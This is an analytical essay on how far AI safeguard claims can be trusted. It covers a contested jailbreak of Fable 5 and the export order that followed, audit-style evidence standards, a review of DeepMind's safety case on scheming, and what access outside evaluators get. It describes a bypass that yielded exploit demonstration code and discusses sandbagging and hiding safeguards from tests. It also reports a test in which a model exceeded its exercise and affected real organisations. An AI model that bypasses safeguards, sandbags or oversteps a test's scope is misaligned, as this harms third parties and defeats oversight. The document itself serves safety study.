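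The tester's judgement was right about the product at the time, but it was out of date within six weeks. Anyone who quoted it in September as a description of Grok 4 would have overestimated the risk, because xAI had changed the safeguards and kept the product's name. The size of the overestimate is less certain, given Stein-Perlman's doubts about xAI's near-zero figures.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

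An outside judgement about a safeguard took Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic released it on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for vetted partners. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his access failed at 9:59 that evening.

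Outsiders can't easily check the government's reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials had not published the order, and Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. The public has only the company's account, some anonymous accounts, and a post on X by a White House adviser.

Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, pieced together the most complete account. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to provide cyberattack information that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this on the Thursday. One of them was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026).

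Officials then held calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote afterwards that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had imposed the controls reluctantly.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complains that the company didn't take the problem seriously enough and lost the government's trust. A source close to Anthropic disputes this, saying that officials gave the company no details and only 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

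The government may have had another reason for the export limits. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits 'partly' due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group of breaking into Mythos 5. Nolan instead summarizes Semafor's reporting as a suspicion that such a group had used Amazon's bypass on Fable 5. The difference matters because Mythos 5 has its cyber safeguards lifted, so a break-in there would have little to do with how well Fable 5's classifiers worked. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the subject with it.

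The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a Commerce Department review of the security concerns.

### The safety margin

Anthropic gave its own explanation the same day in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), based on how a classifier decides what to block. Some cybersecurity requests are plainly harmless, some are plainly dangerous, and others, such as a request to look for security flaws in a program, could come from either an attacker or a defender. Fable 5's classifiers block the dangerous and ambiguous requests. They also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, which Anthropic calls the safety margin.

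The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes near the line they draw. When that line is well inside harmless territory, a small error lets through a harmless request instead of a dangerous one. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing it would annoy customers.

The more harmless requests a classifier blocks as a safety margin, the less likely it is that a bypass of one randomly chosen block lets through dangerous requests. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 50 dangerous kinds of cyber request and 150 ambiguous ones, and a classifier blocks only these. If someone finds a way past the block for one kind, picked at random, there is a 25% chance that it is dangerous. If the developer also blocks 300 harmless kinds, the chance falls to 10%, and the dangerous requests are at least as well protected as before.

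Testers also have two and a half times as many blocked requests to try to get through, so the developer can expect more reports of successful jailbreaks. Anyone who counts bypasses without asking what each one exposed will therefore think the more cautious product is weaker. Real attackers aim for the dangerous requests rather than picking at random, so the margin alone can't show that a particular bypass was harmless, and someone has to check what the model produced.

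Anthropic investigated the bypass and reported that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested eight models on writing the demonstration, and all of them could do it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

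The administration's account is very different. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If that is true, the safety margin is irrelevant.

Anthropic has the better public evidence, because it named the models it compared and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. It also has some outside support. Ma (2026), in *Fortune*, cites the head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the findings and said the research wasn't geared toward offensive purposes. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's own account of the researchers' opinion.

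But the comparison with weaker models shows only that what Amazon obtained was nothing special. The same technique might still have worked on something harder. The government was presumably worried about the most a bypass could achieve, and an easy task establishes only a minimum. To find the maximum, someone would have to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do, and Anthropic's post doesn't describe such a test.

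### What Anthropic had disclosed by 12 June

If Anthropic had not disclosed its overblocking until after the order, this would be a clear case of under-reporting. Officials would have seen a block fail and reasonably assumed that everything it was meant to stop was dangerous.

Anthropic wrote in its launch post on 9 June that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they were "still stricter than would be ideal", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In the system card, published the same day, Anthropic added that the cyber classifiers also block dual-use work, and recommended Opus 4.8 to people who needed to do that work.

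Anthropic used the same reasoning in the card that it relied on three weeks later. An automated attacker had tried to get Fable 5 to complete a set of short cyber tasks and succeeded on 5% of them. Anthropic wrote that this didn't indicate a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and dual-use. In a public competition to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts had produced two successes, both on the simpler and more dual-use tasks.

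Readers of the card also knew that partial bypasses existed. The UK AI Security Institute had found a bypass that worked on single questions within a few hours. In about two more days, it had extended the bypass to some multi-step tasks, though not reliably to long ones. Anthropic says that the US government took part in testing the safeguards before launch, which would have given officials information beyond what was in the card.

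The facts officials needed to ask whether the bypass had exposed anything dangerous were already public, so this is a case of interpretation rather than omission. The June explanation is clearer, since it names the margin and includes diagrams of where different jailbreaks land, and officials might have found it useful on the 12th.

Anthropic did make the harsh reading easier by advertising its safeguards as very nearly unbreakable, so it can't be too surprised that someone treated a small flaw as a large one. The launch post says that the classifiers prevent Fable 5 from making "any progress" on offensive cyber tasks, and only a graph caption adds that nobody was trying to evade them in those tests. The card says that Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This probably refers to universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all cyber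 tasks at once, but the card doesn't specify that, and Jassy was on the phone to officials two days after launch. According to Fox Business, the government judged Anthropic's response against the expectations set before the rollout.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's proposed remedy is a common scale for how bad a jailbreak is, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

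- *Capability gain*: how far it takes the user beyond what other available tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- *Breadth*: how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily someone else could get hold of the technique.

On this scale, Anthropic would give Amazon's bypass a low score for capability gain, because Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. The officials quoted by Fox Business would have to give it high scores for both gain and breadth. With the scale, both sides would have known which tests to run, which would have been very useful on a Friday afternoon with a 90-minute deadline, though it wouldn't have settled the argument.

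The proposal, as published in June, doesn't specify how to combine the four scores into one or who does the scoring. If the developer does it, outsiders must again trust the company whose safeguard has just failed. The capability score also depends on the date, because a jailbreak that unlocks a unique capability in June may no longer do so by December, once weaker models can do the same thing. A severity rating therefore needs a date, just as a description of a safeguard does.

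Anthropic's June example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, when the severity would be obvious without a scale. In its September system card, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and that it had again chosen a wider safety margin because the model's cyber abilities had grown. If "critical" still means something like the June example, the finding rules out very little.

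### What a false alarm costs

The export controls took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic. Nolan quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. The defenders who used Mythos 5 to find and fix security flaws lost it too, and the first US organisations didn't get it back until the government gave its approval on 26 June. French and British politicians concluded that they shouldn't depend on technology that Washington can switch off.

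The government may still have been right to act despite these harms. Suppose a serious cyberattack would do 50 times as much harm as a shutdown. Shutting the model down is worthwhile if it removes more than a 2% chance of such an attack, and an official who had just heard from the head of Amazon might well have put the chance above that. This could justify suspending access for a few days while experts tried the bypass on harder tasks. An eighteen-day suspension is much harder to justify if the evidence was as weak as Anthropic says.

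A false alarm also takes attention away from other risks. An automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models of about that level could usually do, so Fable 5, the restricted product, was by far the hardest of the three to misuse for ordinary hacking. Yet the order did not cover the Opus models, and an official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. That reasoning makes sense for attacks that only Mythos 5 could carry out, but for easier attacks it directs scrutiny at the best-guarded product and away from the ones that would help an attacker more.

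Anthropic responded to the alarm about the bypass by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but admitted that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is probably why Fable 5 scored ten points lower on Mercor's software engineering test after its return. Outsiders could have overestimated the model's danger in June and then underestimated its ability in July, because the extra blocking made it look less able than it was.

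The effect on incentives may last longest. A developer that widens its safety margin annoys customers and sees more harmless bypasses. If regulators treat every bypass as a breach, the easiest response is to block less, so that there is less to bypass. Companies that host R1 face a milder version of the same problem. A host that pays for a filter is safer than one that doesn't, but if evaluators publish only the score for the bare weights, both get 25.2% and the host with the filter has no better score to show its customers.

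Developers and their partners may also become less willing to talk. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, and its warning led to the removal of one of them from the market for eighteen days. After that, a company that finds a small flaw in a partner's safeguards may be more careful about whom it tells.

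## What auditors accept as evidence of a control

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because the AI industry has no agreed rules on what evidence shows that a safeguard works. Financial auditors do have such rules. They check a company's accounts for investors who can't see the books, so they have to decide how far to trust the company's own precautions against error and fraud, which they call controls. Examples include requiring a second employee to approve every large payment and using software that rejects an invoice entered twice.

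The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt with small changes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, and its rules treat controls much as the ISAs do. In August the IAASB (2026) proposed revising its standards on audit evidence and on responding to risk, partly because of new technology. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final versions for the last quarter of 2027.

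### Existence, design and operation

An auditor who wants to rely on a control must first confirm that the company has put it into use, not merely written it in a manual. The auditor then tests the control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's controls, a control is well designed if it would prevent or detect serious errors and fraud when competent people with the necessary authority run it as prescribed. It operates effectively if they did run it that way.

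A rule requiring a second signature on payments has a design flaw if the second signer works for the first and can't refuse. If payments go out without the second signature while that signer is away, the rule has an operating failure. The classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 may have been very well designed, but they didn't operate on its contractors' conversations for about eleven months.

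The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually produce. The examples on the right apply the same ranking to an AI classifier.

| Test, weakest first | For a payment control | For a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the manager whether large payments need two signatures | Ask the developer whether the classifier was on |
| Observation | Watch staff approve a payment | Watch the classifier block a request |
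| Inspection | Read the approval records | Read the classifier's logs for dates the auditor picks |
| Re-performance | Apply the approval rule to past payments | Run stored requests through the same version and compare the results |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Even an honest manager may describe the procedure in the manual without knowing that staff have stopped following it. The PCAOB's general standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor gathers directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Collecting more evidence of the same kind doesn't make up for its poor quality, so hearing the same account from five managers is not much better than hearing it from one.

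An auditor who watches a control sees it only at that moment, and people may behave differently when watched. Paperwork can also be weak evidence. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, warned that a signature confirming a review provides little or no evidence that the review worked. The auditor has to look at what the reviewer investigated and concluded.

Most of what outsiders know about AI safeguards comes from system cards, which mostly count as written answers to an inquiry under this ranking. Even a precise catch rate is information produced by the company. Before using it, an auditor has to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over it, and check that it is precise enough for the purpose.

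Auditors can accept a control as effective even if it fails occasionally. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate and finds no failures in 60 cases. The auditor may conclude that the true rate is probably below 5%, because a control that failed 5% of the time would have only about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of producing 60 clean cases. If an AI safeguard must fail less than once in a thousand requests, an evaluator would need about 3,000 clean trials to be equally confident.

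The absence of past errors doesn't prove much about a control. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the control will fail to catch an error and on how large that error might be, not on whether one has happened yet. Similarly, a developer that reports no known misuse of its model has given little evidence about its safeguards.

### The audit risk model

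Auditors use a simple model to decide how much checking to do themselves:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk and its components. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a serious error. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to such an error before considering any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it.

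The auditor can't change the inherent risk or the company's controls, but can reduce detection risk by doing more work. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 0.05 and judges inherent risk to be 0.8. If the auditor hasn't tested the controls, control risk is 1, and:

detection risk = 0.05 / (0.8 × 1) = 0.0625

If tests of the controls justify a control risk of 0.2, then:

detection risk = 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.3125

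So the auditor can tolerate five times as much detection risk when there is good evidence that the controls work. For example, if a serious error affected one record in twenty and the auditor would recognise it in any record checked, the auditor would need to check 55 records to reduce the chance of missing the error to 6.25%, but only 23 to reduce it to 31.25%.

Audit Assistant's *Key Concept 3 Financial Statement and Assertion Level Risk*, a software company's guide for auditors, quotes the rule from ISA 315 that an auditor who doesn't plan to test controls must assess the risk of error as equal to inherent risk. The auditor therefore gives no credit for an untested control, even if it is well documented. An auditor can't test a control that nobody has disclosed, so it gets no credit either, and the auditor does more direct testing instead.

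This default is cautious. As the PCAOB explains, an auditor who rates control risk too high wastes effort, but the extra tests ordinarily lead to the right answer. An auditor who rates it too low may test too little and miss a serious error. Poor documentation can make an audit longer, which gives companies a reason to document their controls.

Auditors also have to assess inherent risk and control risk separately under ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), Singapore's version of ISA 315. A combined figure of 0.16 could describe a dangerous business with good controls (0.8 × 0.2) or a much safer one with none (0.16 × 1). A guarded model's test score is ambiguous in the same way, and the share of tasks that the safeguards fail to block corresponds to control risk.

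The numbers look more exact than they are. The PCAOB's sampling standard, which gives a longer version of the model that splits detection risk into two parts, states that it isn't meant as a formula covering every factor. Auditors often use words such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers. They don't let good controls completely replace direct testing. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13*, an earlier numbering of its rules on responding to risk, requires direct tests for every significant risk.

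### SOC 2 reports

The SOC 2 report, which covers the controls around a computer system, is a closer comparison for AI than an audit of accounts. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created it for companies that handle other firms' data, such as cloud storage providers. An independent accounting firm examines the provider's security controls, and may also examine those for availability, accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy. The provider usually shares the report with customers privately.

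In each report, the provider's management describes the system, including its services, the software and equipment behind them, the people and procedures involved, and the relevant controls. The accounting firm checks this description against published criteria. The description can fail if it omits or distorts information relevant to its readers, even if every sentence in it is true.

A type 1 report covers the description of the system and the design of its controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures found. Its description must include important changes to the system during that period. A system card is closer to a type 1 report, but without an auditor, because it describes a system around its release date.

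SOC 2 also deals with controls that other parties run. If a provider depends on its customers for some controls, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave, its system description has to list them. If the provider relies on a subcontractor, it can include the subcontractor's controls in the examination or leave them out and say so. An AI developer could use the same format to state that API customers must set up their own fallback, or that a new classifier hasn't reached a particular cloud service yet. Readers now have to piece this together from help pages and announcements.

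AI companies often get SOC 2 reports for their business customers, but these normally cover how the companies protect customer data. They don't establish whether a biology classifier works, and extending them to cover misuse would require new criteria as well as auditors who understand jailbreaks.

Even a type 2 report could miss a safeguard that was off for some users. If the auditor sampled only conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had checked, every one would show a working classifier, and the sample would include none of the contractors' conversations. The PCAOB's sampling standard covers the equivalent problem in accounts, where an auditor can't find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones but can find them by starting from shipping documents. For an AI safeguard, the auditor would start from a list of everything that sends requests to the model and check which requests reached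 the classifier.

### Emission controls that regulators didn't know about

US vehicle rules go further than SOC 2 because they require the manufacturer to list every auxiliary emission control device in its application for certification before it can sell the car. Such a device is any part of the design that senses something, such as temperature, speed or engine revolutions, and uses it to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. It can be a few lines of software. The manufacturer must also state what each device senses and controls, and justify any that make the emission controls less effective.

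The list matters because regulators run the standard test in a laboratory on a fixed driving pattern, which might never activate a device that turns down the pollution controls in hot weather or on a long climb. Such a device is an illegal defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in normal driving, unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as protecting the engine from damage. The regulator can't judge this without knowing that the device exists.

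In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of hiding software in nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States. The software recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The test results were real measurements, but they didn't reflect emissions in normal driving.

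The disclosure rule didn't catch Volkswagen, because a company willing to cheat will also leave the device off its list. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Regulators then spent more than a year pressing for an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted to using the software only when they threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

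The Fiat Chrysler case shows that regulators can enforce the rule without proof of cheating. In January 2017 the EPA accused the company of failing to disclose at least eight devices in about 104,000 diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups. The agency was still investigating whether they were defeat devices, but failing to list them was already a violation. Fiat Chrysler settled in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to terms that included a civil penalty of about $305 million. Its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge in 2022.

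An equivalent list for an AI model would give each safeguard, what triggers it, and any users or conditions for which it is weaker or off. An evaluator could then see whether the test conditions matched the product. As with cars, dishonest developers might not fill in the list, so outsiders would still need their own tests.

### How far this carries over to AI

Audit sampling works best when the future resembles the past. If 60 randomly chosen payments were all properly approved, the next 60 probably will be too. But people search for requests that an AI classifier misses, then repeat them. The classifier could fail on only one in a million ordinary requests and still fail nearly every time against someone who knows a working jailbreak. Fraudsters also adapt, and under AS 2201, auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. However, a successful fraud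 method doesn't usually spread to thousands of strangers within hours, as a jailbreak can. Evidence for an AI safeguard therefore has to include attacks by skilled people, with a record of how hard and how long they tried.

Auditors also need a control to stay the same long enough to test. ISA 330 allows them to reuse evidence from earlier audits for some unchanged controls if they retest each one at least every third audit. A changed control needs a new test. Anthropic changed its safeguards on AI development, cybersecurity and biology within roughly two months of launching Fable 5. If a developer retuned a classifier every week, a sample of 60 cases spread over six months would contain two or three cases from each version, far too few to judge any of them.

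Auditors have a partial solution because ordinary business software changes too. They test the process for changing it, including who can approve a new version, what tests it must pass, and whether anyone can bypass these steps. If that process is sound, they need less evidence about each automated control. The same approach would work quite well for AI safeguards. An auditor could check that a developer runs every retrained classifier against the same set of known attacks, keeps the results, and withdraws any version that does worse. This check wouldn't show how the new version handles an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

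The biggest difference is that a hidden control doesn't distort an auditor's direct tests. An auditor who knows nothing about a company's controls can still catch a wrong invoice by comparing it with the delivery note, so extra direct testing is a safe response to missing information about controls. A hidden safeguard on an AI model does change the test results, so more tests of the same kind only repeat the error in the estimate of the model's ability.

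An evaluator can even count the same safeguard twice. Take the made-up model from earlier that can do 80% of a set of hazardous tasks, with a classifier that blocks 75% of them. The evaluator sees a score of 20% and takes it for the model's unguarded ability. Later the developer describes the classifier, truthfully, and the evaluator gives it credit:

0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

The correct figure for direct requests is 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.20. The late disclosure led the evaluator to estimate a quarter of that. Without the disclosure, the evaluator would at least have had the right figure for the guarded product.

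Direct testing is also limited because nobody can sample real catastrophes. An auditor who distrusts the controls can look at more transactions, but an evaluator can't wait for a few attempted biological attacks and count how many the safeguards stopped. When direct tests alone can't provide enough evidence, auditors have to assess the controls, whether or not doing so saves work. Most severe AI risks seem to fall into this category, so setting control risk to 1 is only a starting point for them.

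Layered safeguards also need different treatment from duplicate controls in a company. Under AS 2201, an auditor needn't test a redundant control unless redundancy is the objective. In AI, redundancy usually is the objective, because developers expect each layer to fail sometimes. Evaluators could sensibly follow the PCAOB's sampling standard, under which auditors treat controls that work only in combination as one procedure and count the failures of the whole. An evaluator who does this won't overestimate the protection from classifiers that miss the same requests.

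Auditors can insist on all this because they have access. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 200*, the Australian version of ISA 200, makes it a premise of every audit that management will provide all the relevant information it knows of, anything else the auditor requests for the audit, and unrestricted access to staff. If a company restricts an audit of its controls, the PCAOB requires the auditor to withdraw or to state that no opinion is possible. AI evaluators rarely have this access or a duty to withhold conclusions without it. But they could already decline to give a conclusion about safeguards they weren't allowed to examine.

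### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt auditing to frontier AI. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, and other contributors came from evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They stand to benefit from more auditing, but they are also among those who know best what outside testers can't currently see.

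Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

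Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would assume still less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. No AI audit available today could therefore rule out that a developer is deliberately hiding a safeguard, or switching one on for the test, as in the Volkswagen case. AAL-1 and AAL-2 should still help with the more ordinary problem of a company that forgets to mention something or doesn't realise that a filter is off.

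The scale resembles the PCAOB's ranking of tests in that an audit gets a higher level the less it relies on the company's word. Unlike that ranking, it applies to a whole audit, so a single level could hide uneven evidence, such as excellent logs for the biology classifier but only a manager's assurance about account bans. A useful audit report would give the evidence for each safeguard as well as the overall level.

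Brundage and colleagues warn that, because systems change, an accurate finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". They say each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. A finding about a classifier, for example, might expire when the developer retrains the classifier. They propose combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with a new review after a major release or incident and automated monitoring of settings that change often.

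They also want auditors to examine the organisation behind the product, including models that only its staff can use. They use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component and treating the result as a judgement of the whole.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

An audit-style review of a published AI safety argument has found a control with almost no evidence behind it. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) reports what six reviewers found after each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case.

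DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, according to DeepMind's tests. The argument depends on a safeguard as well as on the model's abilities, because the stealth requirement assumes oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill to cause such harm.

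Barrett and colleagues found very little evidence that this oversight works. DeepMind labelled its support as threat modelling and examples, but its paper contained no formal threat model, worked example or case study for the claim. Nor did DeepMind specify what the oversight consisted of in practice. The reviewers pointed out that an AI system can act faster than an employee and produce more than people can realistically check, and that human overseers get tired of alerts and come to trust the machine. In an auditor's terms, DeepMind credited a control without describing its design or testing its operation.

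The reviewers offered two counterexamples from outside AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth. The CrowdStrike case is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion the reviewers had set as the financial threshold for severe harm.

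The safety case also didn't specify what system it covered. It had no system model showing whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails. It didn't make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. A reader couldn't tell which safeguards DeepMind was relying on, or whether they would be present wherever the model was used.

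The reviewers then graded the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did poorly on these particular stealth and awareness tasks, but only weak support for the claim the safety case needed, that the model lacked these abilities in real use. One reason was that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, so the model could have scored low on purpose.

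Some of this criticism may be harsher than the document deserves. The reviewers couldn't determine whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release. They had little contact with the company, so it may have had better evidence that it hadn't published. They also praised DeepMind for making its argument unusually explicit, which allowed them to find the gaps. A vaguer document would have given them less to criticise, so developers may have a reason to be less explicit.

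The case concerned a model's own behaviour, so it can't show how good the evidence is for classifiers that stop human misuse. But the reviewers' advice on secrecy applies to both. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer who has to withhold evidence say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

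## What outside evaluators are told and given

Private disclosure to trusted reviewers helps only if they get enough evidence to separate a model's ability from the effect of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one arrangement that came close. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. This voluntary work began as consultation and grew over about a year into continuing access at several stages of development.

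### What each kind of access reveals

Anthropic gave the two institutes models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded. Running the same tasks at both ends gives an evaluator both unknowns in the earlier formula, and the setups in between show what each safeguard contributes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model attempts 100 hazardous tasks in four setups:

| Setup | Tasks completed |
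|---|---|
| No safeguards | 80 |
| Refusal training only | 40 |
| Classifier only | 30 |
| Both | 25 |

Refusal training alone lets through half of the tasks the model could complete, and the classifier alone lets through three-eighths. If they failed independently, the guarded product would complete 80 × 0.5 × 0.375 = 15 tasks. It completes 25, so the two safeguards must be missing many of the same requests. If the classifier didn't cover some users' conversations, as happened with Anthropic's contractors, the score for those users would rise to 40. An evaluator with only the first and last rows couldn't know about the overlap or the higher score.

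The institutes also got helpful-only variants, which Anthropic says made it possible to score harmful answers precisely and measure capability. Testing a helpful-only model is the most direct way to avoid mistaking a blocked answer for an inability to answer, but the evaluator still needs to know how often the model refuses and whether the developer made it from the final weights or an earlier version. If a variant refuses 5% of tasks, Manski's bound leaves a range of five percentage points, which most evaluators could accept.

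Classifier scores are a less obvious request. A classifier typically gives each message a score, and the system blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. CAISI and AISI could see these scores directly. Unlike a message getting through, a score shows that the classifier was on and how close it came to blocking the message. If the developer later changes the threshold, the evaluator can use the old scores to work out which test messages the new threshold would block.

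Anthropic also gave the institutes documents covering the safeguards' architecture and known vulnerabilities, along with internal safeguards reports and the content policy, down to specific prohibited requests. When a guarded model answers a worrying question, the classifier may have failed, or the safeguard may be working as designed because the developer decided to allow that question. An evaluator can't tell which without knowing what the policy prohibits.

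A log of blocks and fallbacks would record, for each task, which safeguard fired, when, and which model finished the job. Anthropic doesn't mention giving the institutes one, though people with classifier scores could reconstruct much of it. For testers without such privileges, a log may be the most worthwhile option, because it takes the developer little work, reveals less than a classifier score, and would have cleared up most of the confusion over Fable 5's benchmark results.

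Finally, evaluators can be given access to the developer's staff. During critical phases, Anthropic kept daily channels open with the institutes and held frequent technical discussions. Staff can answer questions an evaluator didn't know to put in writing, such as whether anyone retrained the classifier halfway through the test.

These claims about Anthropic's openness come from Anthropic itself, and they describe what it shared with two government bodies that have security expertise. A university group with an ordinary user account receives none of what those bodies were given.

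Giving evaluators a model with its safeguards off also carries a risk that giving them documents doesn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 in which AISI had the cyber safeguards off and, as was its standard practice, deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI needed the safeguards off to measure the model's hacking ability, but an evaluator who asks for an unguarded model takes over some of the developer's responsibility for containing it. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on as standard.

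### Putting the question in writing

An evaluator who can't get several configurations of a model can at least ask the developer to state the relevant facts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered about GPT-5 before release. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities and its monitoring of the model's reasoning weren't misleading.

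One assurance METR sought was that OpenAI hadn't trained the model in a way that might teach it to hold back on METR's tests, for instance by training it to refuse to discuss certain dangerous abilities. The tests measured how well the model worked autonomously, and refusals learned in biology might have carried over to unrelated tasks.

Auditors rank inquiry as the weakest kind of evidence, and a written assurance is still only inquiry. But it has two advantages over silence. Someone at the company has to find out the answer before signing, and may discover in the process that a filter was on. And if the answer is wrong, the company has made a false statement, which is harder to excuse than an omission. A good checklist would include a question that no published card reliably answers, which is whether any safeguard changed or weakened responses on the test account without leaving a sign.

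METR continued to use this method for Claude Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with one employee, and a questionnaire about the model's abilities and "control factors" (METR, 2026). It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, with access to the model's reasoning. That access helps distinguish refusals from failures, because a model that declines a task often writes in its reasoning that it is declining. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it, so the summary is best read as a text that both organizations agreed on.

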